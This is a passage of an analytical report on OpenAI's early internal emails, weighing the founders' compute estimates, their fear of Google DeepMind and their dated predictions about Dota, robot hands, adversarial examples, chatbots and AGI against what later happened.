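Based on this argument, Sutskever asked to expand the cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000. That would make it 8.3 times as large, close to the tenfold increase he had wanted in June. The 4,400 additional GPUs would cost no more than $12 million, or at most about $2,700 each. He also wanted to increase the staff from 55 to 80 by January 2018, 120 a year later and 200 by January 2020, because the number of "smart people trying out ideas" now limited OpenAI. The hiring request fits his admission that the algorithm was still missing.

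The most ambitious request was for "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He discussed a four-chip card that somebody had offered to build within two years. With enough of these cards, OpenAI would be almost level with Google. He thought a design by the chip company Cerebras was far ahead of both that card and Google's chips, and wanted exclusive access to it if it was real. His confidence in tenfold yearly gains came from new chips like these, built to do many calculations at once.

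Sutskever gave no reason for his estimate that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware. That sum is more than 800 times the $12 million he was requesting, but he expected to increase spending exponentially every year. If OpenAI had spent $12 million in 2017 and five times as much each year after that, its total spending would have reached $9.4 billion in 2021. The growth rate is only an illustration, but it shows that the $10 billion estimate and a four-year deadline could be compatible.

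### Karpathy's simpler view

Karpathy went further in January 2018, suggesting to Musk that compute alone might be enough for AGI. In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he argued that the core algorithms had remained largely unchanged since about the 1990s and that progress came mainly from compute, data and infrastructure. He added that anyone could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but that an algorithm was "inert" without scale.

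If compute is sufficient for AGI, Sutskever's 2 to 4 years of searching for an algorithm are unnecessary, and AGI can arrive as soon as the hardware is available. Karpathy did not draw that conclusion. He was arguing that Tesla should fund OpenAI, a proposal that looked better the more compute mattered.

He also mentioned data, which Sutskever did not discuss in the published text of the July email. People who believed in self-play had little reason to worry about data, since the agents would generate their own experience by playing.

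### How fast the hardware really improved

Chips improved far more slowly than the tenfold a year Sutskever had expected. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300, which began selling in 2025. The newer chip has about 200 times the performance at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation. Performance therefore rose roughly 80% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes almost four years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found a slower rise of 36% a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which would make chips only 3.4 times faster after four years.

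The tenfold figure was correct for the growth in compute used in the largest training runs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from May 2018, found that this compute had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. Better chips were part of the reason, but most of the growth came from researchers who found ways to use more chips together and were willing to pay for them. Sutskever may have seen the same trend in July 2017 and attributed too much of it to hardware improvements.

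Even total training compute did not keep up that pace. Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much. Growth slowed but continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that training costs were growing 3.5 times a year.

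The largest individual training runs provide a rougher check on Sutskever's forecast. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. That is about a 3,300-fold increase in eight years, whereas Sutskever expected a 10,000-fold increase in four. Either estimate could be off by a factor of two or three, and companies no longer disclose much about their newest models, but errors of that size would not bring the growth up to the rate he expected.

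### Training for months

The rule of 7 to 10 days was never very strict. OpenAI's 2018 analysis includes training times for nine well-known systems. The times run from 4 to 30 days, with a median of 10, and only two fall within Sutskever's range. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that he helped build, took five to six days. A translation model took 10, the image classifier VGG took 15, and Google's automated search for better network designs took 28.

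Since then, final training runs have become much longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond nine months, a developer would do better economically to start later than to train for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

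Sutskever's point about psychology may still be true of everyday research. Developers can test their ideas in shorter, smaller experiments before a training run of several months, and OpenAI's 2024 spending is consistent with this. He did not foresee that developers would then commit to a final run too long to iterate on.

Not every breakthrough needed the largest computers. In June 2017, the month of the first bi-weekly update, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design used in later language models. OpenAI estimated that training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Transformer's total was less than VGG's and about a 900th of the estimate for Google's translation system. A key idea was therefore already public when Sutskever wrote, and it had come from a fairly modest experiment. Researchers later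 learned how useful the idea was by applying more compute, which is closer to Karpathy's view than to the claim that they needed vast machines to find the right algorithm.

### The $10 billion estimate

A budget of $10 billion was far too low for a leading AI company. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Musk received the 2017 estimate, and his company SpaceXAI now owns a data center in Memphis that cost more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026 and projected $58 billion for early 2027. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of November the site had the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Sutskever had asked for 5,000 GPUs, each much slower than an H100.

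Sutskever, though, was estimating only the hardware needed to build AGI, while the companies' bills also cover buildings, failed experiments and answering customers' questions. A single training run still costs much less than those bills. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate includes only the cost of the part of the chips' working life that the run used, so a developer may need billions of dollars' worth of chips for a run that costs a few hundred million.

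The estimate could therefore still turn out to be right if one run on $10 billion of chips produces AGI, but only if "hardware" means the chips used in that run and not everything a company buys on the way there. Sutskever did not write which he meant, but he was explaining to Musk how much money OpenAI would have to raise, and the total matters more for that purpose.

### Language models first

Developers of today's systems first pretrain a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward for doing well. They did not build these systems by having agents compete in a simulation.

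By the end of 2018, OpenAI itself was changing direction. On 17 December, Altman told Musk that after one more Dota tournament OpenAI would call one of its main lines of reinforcement learning "complete". He said it was making fast progress on language, and he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year. He also reported progress in OpenAI's continuing work with groups of agents in simulated worlds, but he now hoped that unsupervised learning would give models "some level of conceptual understanding".

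Pretraining also addressed some of the missing ideas on Sutskever's list. His example of transfer involved counting, multiplying and solving word problems, and a model pretrained on text can do all three without a separate algorithm for each step. It learned this from human writing, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary as training material.

Reinforcement learning later regained much of its importance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Sutskever was right that systems could improve a great deal by learning from their own attempts. But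 reasoning models start with what they have learned from human text, and developers can reward them by checking their answers, without an opponent.

### Did the forecast depend on the premises that failed?

The dates depended heavily on how fast compute grew, but not on whether the growth came from faster chips or more money. If Sutskever had in mind 10,000 times the compute of 2017, his calculation can be repeated with the rates that Epoch AI and Rahman measured. The results are rough because most of those rates are from later years.

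| What grows | Growth per year | Time to reach 10,000 times | AGI after 2 to 4 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware speed, as Sutskever expected | 10 times | 4 years (July 2021) | 2023 to 2025 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 5.7 years (spring 2023) | 2025 to 2027 |
| The same, without the gain from longer runs | 3.6 times | 7.2 years (autumn 2024) | 2026 to 2028 |
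| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 23 years (2040) | 2042 to 2044 |
| Chip speed in 16-bit calculations | 1.36 times | 30 years (2047) | 2049 to 2051 |

Better chips alone would move the early end of Sutskever's forecast to the 2040s. Investors' willingness to pay for more chips and longer training runs brings it back to within about three years of what he wrote. His email described this rising spending as something OpenAI would need to stay ahead.

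The 7-to-10-day rule failed, but that helps the forecast. A nine-month run lasts about 27 to 39 times as long as the experiments Sutskever had in mind, so developers can reach a given amount of compute on slower machines.

The mistake about self-play is a more serious problem for the forecast. Sutskever gave the figure of 2 to 4 years for experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation", so progress by another method cannot confirm it. His broader claim, that ideas follow once the compute is there, has held up fairly well if self-play was only one way to find the algorithm. The compute threshold was also a guess, and no later measurement of chips or spending can show whether 10,000 times the compute of 2017 was the right amount.

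## Did the founders believe that Google DeepMind was ahead?

Yes, the founders believed that Google was ahead in money and computing power, and its lead over OpenAI in both was enormous. They disagreed about whether Google also had better results and whether OpenAI could catch up. They wrote far less about how close DeepMind was to AGI. Only Musk put odds on that, in February 2016, and none of them gave a technical reason to think DeepMind was close.

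### Fear of Google before and after the launch

In May 2015, before OpenAI had a name or any staff, Altman wanted "someone other than Google" to build AI first. That November, Musk suggested the name "Freemind" for the laboratory, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

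At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that Page had called him a "specieist", Fortune (2026) reported, apparently for putting humans ahead of machines. Musk also said Page was unconcerned that AI might wipe out humanity. Brockman testified that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis in the same period, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. He said the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

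Each man's account helped his own side. Musk needed the jury to see OpenAI as a charity with a public purpose, and it helped Brockman if Musk looked obsessed. But Musk's old emails support both accounts, since they show his fear as well as his obsession.

On launch day in December 2015, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but added, "I like the odds." He had reason to sound cheerful to new recruits. In 2016 he wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He felt that DeepMind was playing in the Super Bowl and OpenAI in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies chase toys. By February 2016, DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it was obviously making major progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there".

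In December 2016, a year after the launch, Musk told associates at Neuralink that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" (Exhibit 559). He wondered whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency. This message is better evidence of his opinion than the launch-day letter because he was not using it to hire or hurry anyone at OpenAI.

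### Chips and money

In an email of 12 July 2017, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI 600. Brain therefore had about 167 times as many as OpenAI, and Facebook 25 to 33 times as many. He attributed Brain's impressive results over the previous year to its having "an order of magnitude or two more GPUs than anyone", though by his own figures it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook.

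Sutskever had worked at Google, but he did not explain where these figures came from, and he was asking for money for GPUs in the same email. He did not count Google's TPUs, the chips it designed for neural networks, so he may have underestimated the company's computing power.

DeepMind could not freely use all of Google's GPUs. Sutskever wrote that it had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, and that Brain's work apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. For a line of research he called "question asking", DeepMind allowed 50 GPUs per researcher. OpenAI's 600 GPUs came to about 11 for each of its 55 employees. He was asking for 5,000, which would have provided more than 60 for each of the 80 employees he planned to have in January 2018. OpenAI could therefore hope to match DeepMind in GPUs per person, though it could not come close to Google's total.

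At the tenfold yearly speedup Sutskever expected, a 167-fold advantage amounts to a lead of a little over two years. If Google had put all of Brain's GPUs into one experiment, it could have reached any given amount of compute about two years before OpenAI, provided neither bought more chips. That lead would frighten anyone who thought the winner might control AGI. But the estimate covers only compute, and Sutskever did not suggest that Google had found the ideas he thought were still missing.

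DeepMind also had much more money than OpenAI. Karpathy told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 had been around $250 million, not including compute, and guessed that they might have risen to about $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016 and could easily afford this. OpenAI reported around $33 million in revenue on its tax return for 2017, according to The Verge. These figures compare DeepMind's spending with OpenAI's revenue, and some of Musk's gifts had gone through another nonprofit, but neither fact comes close to explaining a fifteenfold difference.

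Musk contributed to the shortage. In August 2017 his money manager, Jared Birchall, told him that he had withheld the usual quarterly donation of $5 million to OpenAI and asked whether to keep withholding it, and Musk said yes. Five months later, Musk warned the others that OpenAI needed far more money.

Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, also said Google was ahead. In a September 2025 deposition, a lawyer asked him whether Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. "I would say so, yeah," he answered, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

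### Papers, people and working systems

On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had each submitted between 20 and 30. Karpathy called the count "an imperfect measure", because not every company made publishing a priority. Forty-two minutes later, Musk forwarded the count to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" (Exhibit 749).

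The count was poor evidence for such a strong conclusion. It included rejected papers, so it mostly measured how much research each institution had written up. Musk had also been worrying about OpenAI's chances for more than a year and may have taken the chart as confirmation of what he already thought.

Brockman answered that evening that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers or try to get many accepted, but he expected it to have the most accepted papers per submitter. He preferred to compare working systems, and wrote, "We benchmark well on this axis." He counted two major demonstrations in the previous five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and OpenAI's bot for one-on-one Dota.

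Brockman's measure was more relevant than Karpathy's, but it also favored OpenAI. Counting one demonstration for each laboratory makes them look level, although OpenAI's was in Dota's one-against-one mode, a restricted version of the game. He went on to list eight other breakthroughs that practitioners admired. Two were DeepMind's: WaveNet, which generates speech, and a system that learned to play Atari games. People who now worked at OpenAI had contributed to three, but they had done that work earlier, at Google or in graduate school. None came from OpenAI. The list is stronger evidence for his claim that OpenAI had hired excellent researchers than for his claim that it was already keeping up.

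OpenAI had some evidence that its ideas were competitive. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Karpathy saw this sort of borrowing as a danger, and warned Musk that an underfunded laboratory that published its research might be helping Google "for free".

The founders had competed with Google for researchers from the beginning. When Altman warned Musk of DeepMind's counteroffers on launch day, he added that the lab had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, another AI conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Brockman, the founding team got $100,000 more the next day. Musk said in a deposition that Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had done everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped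 speaking to him when Sutskever chose OpenAI.

OpenAI could sometimes compete on salary. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind had offered one recruit $250,000 a year in total, while OpenAI's founding staff were paid $275,000 plus stock. Facebook had discussed about $1.25 million with another recruit. By January 2018 Brockman thought OpenAI had "the most talent dense team in the field", and that when it lost people, the reason was almost always pay.

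Musk was hiring from OpenAI too. He hired Karpathy for Tesla in June 2017, joking that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In February 2018 he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four more people to Tesla.

Although Brockman objected to the paper count, he told Musk that he agreed "completely we must change trajectory". He wanted custom chips, a huge data center and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He and Musk disagreed mainly about how to change course, since Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI and Musk was coming to prefer Tesla.

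### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By Sutskever's count, Facebook also had a large lead over OpenAI in GPUs, yet the founders never wrote about Facebook with nearly as much dread. They worried about DeepMind because they thought it was trying to build AGI and because they distrusted Hassabis, who ran it. Musk had complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, while objecting to the control Musk wanted over OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him of his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and said they shared it.

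None of the three gave a reason for thinking Hassabis wanted such power. In July 2018 Zilis told Musk a rumor she had heard from Altman and another friend, that some of Hassabis's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared he might spy on them. The rumor was at best second-hand, and it was about how he ran a company rather than whether he wanted such power.

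Zilis had made a more drastic suggestion on 16 February 2018, around the time Musk left the board. She texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down" (Exhibit 761). She thought Musk underestimated his ability to influence Hassabis and that it would be irresponsible not to try. The released texts do not show how he might have done it. Musk replied that he doubted he could "in a meaningful way" and suggested a phone call that night.

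Zilis's message is the clearest sign that someone in the group thought DeepMind was on course to win, since there would be little reason to slow it down unless its speed mattered. But she did not say when she expected DeepMind to succeed. She was also an investor and adviser, not a researcher who had looked at DeepMind's work, and she was repeating a fear common among her friends.

The writer of the undated note about becoming "kings of this industry", whom PC Gamer identifies as Altman, both fears competition from DeepMind and dismisses it. The writer refers to "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever" and the need to "get there first", but then predicts that DeepMind will "never do that much that's interesting". "Brain" is probably Google Brain. The attribution is too uncertain to establish what Altman thought, but somebody close to OpenAI was apparently less impressed by DeepMind than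 Musk was.

There is little direct evidence of what people at DeepMind believed. Google was not a party to the lawsuit, and the exhibits released by 1 May 2026 include no DeepMind estimate of its lead or of when AGI would come. They do include Hassabis's 2 January 2016 email to Musk, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives in full. Hassabis wrote that publishing AI openly was no "panacea" for safety, that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous", and that he would like to hear Musk's counterarguments.

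Hassabis's email linked to a blog post about a scenario that Sutskever called a "hard takeoff" in his reply, in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to react. Sutskever accepted that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication could help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". The argument gave both laboratories reason to fear a reckless rival. Someone who distrusted Hassabis could also read his email as a case for leaving AI in his hands. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as more interested at the time in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries than in dominating anyone.

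Google does seem to have taken OpenAI seriously as a competitor for staff and public goodwill. Besides the counteroffers, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman in May 2016, apparently worried that OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI private was wrong. Brockman also believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry group, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's side, and Google could have competed hard for researchers without thinking it might lose a race to AGI.

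### From "certain failure" to 0%

Musk decided in early 2018 that OpenAI could not compete with Google on its own. On 1 February he wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla had a small chance. According to OpenAI, he said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. In November he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video-game company Valve, that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could gather the resources to be an effective counterweight (Exhibit 844). He thought Tesla, with billions of dollars a year in cash flow, might have "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

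Altman gave Musk a more hopeful report on 17 December 2018. He said OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. He was also arranging to move its computing from Google to Microsoft, which means that OpenAI had been renting computers from the company it most feared.

Nine days later, Musk wrote that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was 0%, "not 1%". He thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough and OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He also linked to a New York Times article about AlphaZero's success at chess and wrote that DeepMind was doing "a lot more than this". In the trial copy of the email, Exhibit 853, Musk says that humanity's future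 is in the hands of Demis. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email in 2024.

Altman asked to meet and discuss how to raise the percentage, without accepting Musk's estimate or calling it absurd. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a good way to get the capital it needed, but was carrying the plan out too slowly. "None of us want to be Bezos here!" he wrote. Musk answered that OpenAI would "only get further behind" and told Altman to "always overestimate competitors", as he had advised Sutskever in 2016. If Musk was following his own advice, he may have chosen 0% partly to shock the others into action.

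### Was Musk right about OpenAI's chances?

OpenAI made the dramatic change Musk said it needed. By 6 March 2019, ten weeks after his email, it had set up its capped-profit company and raised a first round led by Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla. Altman told Musk he was now discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment", and Microsoft invested later that year. OpenAI was also shifting its research toward language. Its later success can't show whether Musk's 0% estimate was right, because he was predicting what would happen without such a change, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have achieved with the money it had in 2018.

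Altman later made much the same argument about money. On 1 October 2020 he texted Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get them with the least compromise. Musk had just complained in public that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, so Altman had good reason to answer with Musk's own argument. But he also testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

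In the same text from 2020, Altman called GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, "the most powerful language model in existence". He was praising his own product, but if he was right, OpenAI led the world in an important kind of AI before it had the billions it supposedly needed to compete. Musk was therefore probably wrong that it needed billions a year *immediately*. OpenAI still might not have managed on donations, because Microsoft's first investment may have been essential to GPT-3.

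A probability of zero was too confident, because OpenAI might have found an idea as cheap to test as the Transformer. A small chance of that would have justified an estimate of 1% or 2%.

Some of Musk's other predictions are easier to judge, because he did not make them depend on OpenAI staying as it was:

| Date | Musk's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2018 | Tesla is the only path with any hope of matching Google | Wrong. OpenAI found its capital at Microsoft |
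| 16 February 2018 | OpenAI has "little chance" of being a serious force if he focuses on Tesla's AI | It became one without him, which counts against the prediction but does not rule out that the odds were poor |
| Late December 2018 | OpenAI will "only get further behind" DeepMind and Google | Wrong by 2020 in language models, if Altman's description of GPT-3 is fair |

Karpathy also made the first mistake when he expected a partnership with a company such as Apple or Amazon to fail because the two cultures would clash. He did not mention Microsoft, which had already agreed in 2016 to supply OpenAI with cheap computing.

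Four years after the 0% email, Musk was impressed by OpenAI's progress. On 3 December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, he called it "scary good" and wrote that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI", Fortune (2022) reported. ChatGPT forced Google to respond. In December 2025, Altman declared a company-wide "code red" to improve ChatGPT after strong gains by Google's Gemini, according to Telecomlive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman*.

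## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Most of the founders' dated predictions were too early, and several have not yet come true. OpenAI's Dota bot beat the best players about when Ilya Sutskever said it would, and he was right that no AI would pass the Turing test by July 2020. But a robot hand solved a Rubik's cube two years later than he expected, AI systems began to win programming contests consistently about six years after his deadline, and nobody has "completely solved" robotics. The early end of his forecast for AGI was 2023–2025, and those years passed without agreement that it had arrived. Greg Brockman's ten-year forecast runs until January 2028.

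The outcomes of the predictions are below, except those of the hardware forecasts and Musk's 0% estimate. When a writer gave a number of months or years, the deadline runs from the date of the message.

| Date and source | Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2016, Sutskever | OpenAI will have a "conventionally significant result" | August to November 2016 | It published influential work on image generators in June 2016 | Probably met, but the standard is loose |
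| 19 February 2016, Musk | DeepMind has a 10% to 50% chance of "creating a deep mind" | February 2018 to February 2019 | DeepMind did not create one | One outcome cannot settle it |
| 12 June 2017, Sutskever | OpenAI will solve one-against-one Dota | 12 July 2017 | The bot beat top professionals on 7–11 August | Missed by a month |
| 12 June 2017, Sutskever | A robot hand will solve a cube, spin a pen or rotate balls | 12 December 2017 | A hand solved the cube on 15 October 2019 | Missed by 22 months |
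| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | OpenAI will completely solve adversarial examples | 31 August 2017 | Nobody has a complete defence | Missed, still unmet |
| 20 July 2017, Sutskever | The Dota bot will beat all humans | 20 August 2017 | It beat the best professionals but lost to other players' tricks | Partly met |
| 20 July 2017, Sutskever | The physical hand will solve the cube | September 2017 | 15 October 2019 | Missed by two years |
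| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | Robotics will be completely solved | July 2020 | Most household and assembly tasks are still too hard | Missed, still unmet |
| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | AI will solve a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | OpenAI has had a strong claim since October 2026 | Missed, probably met six years late |
| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | AIs will consistently win programming contests | July 2020 | They did so between March and August 2026 | Missed by about six years |
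| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | There will be convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Google had a good one in January 2020, and the public got ChatGPT in November 2022 | Arguable |
| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | Nobody will pass the Turing test | July 2020 | The first strong pass came in March 2025 | Correct |
| 31 January 2018, Brockman | OpenAI is on course to solve safety in broad strokes | January 2021 | OpenAI was still looking for a solution in 2023 | Missed |
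| 31 January 2018, Karpathy | Tesla could have full self-driving in 2 to 3 years | January 2020 to January 2021 | Drivers still had to supervise the cars | Missed |
| 23 April 2018, Altman, as told by Zilis | OpenAI will beat the game Montezuma's Revenge "shortly" | None | July 2018 with a human demonstration, October 2018 without | Met |
| 17 December 2018, Altman | OpenAI will play professionals at unrestricted Dota | March 2019 | It beat the world champions on 13 April, with restrictions | Narrowly missed |
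| 17 December 2018, Altman | OpenAI will show cube, pen and ball tricks with a robot hand | March 2019 | It showed the cube in October | Missed |
| 17 December 2018, Altman | He hopes for short stories and a good dialogue bot | December 2019 | GPT-2 wrote short passages in February 2019, but the bot came in 2022 | Half met at best |
| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | AGI could arrive in six to eight years at the earliest | July 2023 to July 2025 | No agreement that it arrived | Not borne out, not refuted |
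| 31 January 2018, Brockman | AGI can happen within ten years | January 2028 | Still open | Open |

### Did the Dota bot beat all humans?

Sutskever first wrote on 12 June 2017 that OpenAI would solve one-against-one Dota in a month. A month later, the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, but people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". On 20 July he reported that the bot was "no longer exploitable" and on track to beat every human in another month.

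The bot beat the best professionals with more than a week to spare. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists a 10–0 win on 9 August over Arteezy, whom the company considered the top player overall, and a 6–0 win the next day over SumaiL, the top one-on-one player. On 11 August the bot beat the former world champion Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin twice on stage at the game's main annual tournament, as Morris (2017) reported for Fortune.

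The bot did not beat *all* humans. OpenAI let visitors to the tournament try to defeat it by any means, and in more than 1,000 games they found three kinds of trick that worked. Some players lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start. Several players rated 6,000 to 7,000, lower than nearly all the professionals the bot had beaten, killed it early by landing the same spell three to five times. So Sutskever had been wrong in July to call the bot unexploitable.

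The bot also had more help than the first announcement suggested. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) described it as having learned "from scratch by self-play". Five days later the company said that staff had approved a list of item purchases for the bot and trained its opening manoeuvre separately. After a professional won a game by buying a magic wand early, staff added that purchase to the list. People were finding and fixing the bot's weaknesses up to the last week. This help hardly affects the verdict, since Sutskever had predicted only the result, not how the bot would be trained.

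Altman's plan for the five-against-five game came almost as close. He wanted to play any willing professional team "on an unrestricted game" in the first quarter of 2019. OpenAI's system beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April. The match was two weeks late, and the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's hundred or more heroes.

### The robot hand

By 20 July 2017, OpenAI could solve a Rubik's cube with a simulated robot hand, and Sutskever expected the physical hand to do the same in September. A year later, the physical hand could still only turn a block. It first solved the cube in October 2019, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), but it succeeded in only 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 rotations and 20% when it needed 26, the maximum.

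Getting the network to work in simulation took two months, and getting it to work on the real hand took another 26, according to Irpan (2019). He thought robot hardware was "terrible to work with", especially hands, because they have so many moving joints. A simulation also has to reproduce friction and elasticity, which are hard to measure. OpenAI eventually trained the network on many varied simulations instead of looking for one accurate one. It started with a single simulated setting and widened the range of cube sizes, weights and frictions each time the network did well enough. A network that could handle all these variations could usually handle the real cube too. In June 2017 Sutskever had expected a different learning method, called HER, to be enough.

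*Cube Controversy* recounts how some critics denied that OpenAI had taught the robot to solve the cube, because the neural networks moved the fingers but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the moves. This objection applies more to OpenAI's publicity than to Sutskever's forecast. He was evidently interested in dexterity, since his June update listed the cube alongside pen spinning.

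### Problems that OpenAI expected to solve outright

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's defence against such examples was "starting to work" and that it would "completely solve" the problem by the end of August. OpenAI's researchers were still finding better attacks eight days later, when he reported that OpenAI had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from all angles.

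The problem lasted many years beyond that summer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences, found that seven relied on the same weakness, and broke six of those completely and one partly. In December 2018 Altman still only hoped for a model that would "never make an image classification mistake a human wouldn't". Researchers have since made networks harder to fool, but a complete defence has to stop every attack, including those not yet invented.

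OpenAI also missed Brockman's deadline of January 2021 for solving safety "in broad strokes". In July 2023, two and a half years later, it started a team, co-led by Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and acknowledged that it had no solution yet. "Broad strokes" is a vague standard, but meeting it would probably require a solution to this central problem.

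### Chatbots and the Turing test

Sutskever expected "convincing chatbots" by July 2020, but he thought no machine would pass the Turing test by then. In that test, a person chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. He was right about the test. Whether he was right about the chatbots depends on who they had to convince.

In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but did not release it. Human raters judged Meena's replies sensible and specific 79% of the time, compared with 86% for people's replies. The first chatbot that convinced the public was ChatGPT, in November 2022. That was more than two years after Sutskever's deadline and almost three years after the end of 2019, when Altman had hoped to have "a good dialogue bot". Altman's other hope, for short stories, came closer to being met. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote a coherent, widely quoted passage about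 English-speaking unicorns, though OpenAI had picked it from ten tries. The passage was a few paragraphs long and read more like a news report than a story.

AI first passed the Turing test in about 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. In an experiment Jones and Bergen reported in 2024, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but each judge spoke to only one partner, and real people still scored higher, at 67%. March 2025 is therefore the better date. A longer test with expert judges would be harder, but Alan Turing's own prediction about how machines would do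 was also based on five minutes of questioning.

### When did AIs start winning programming contests?

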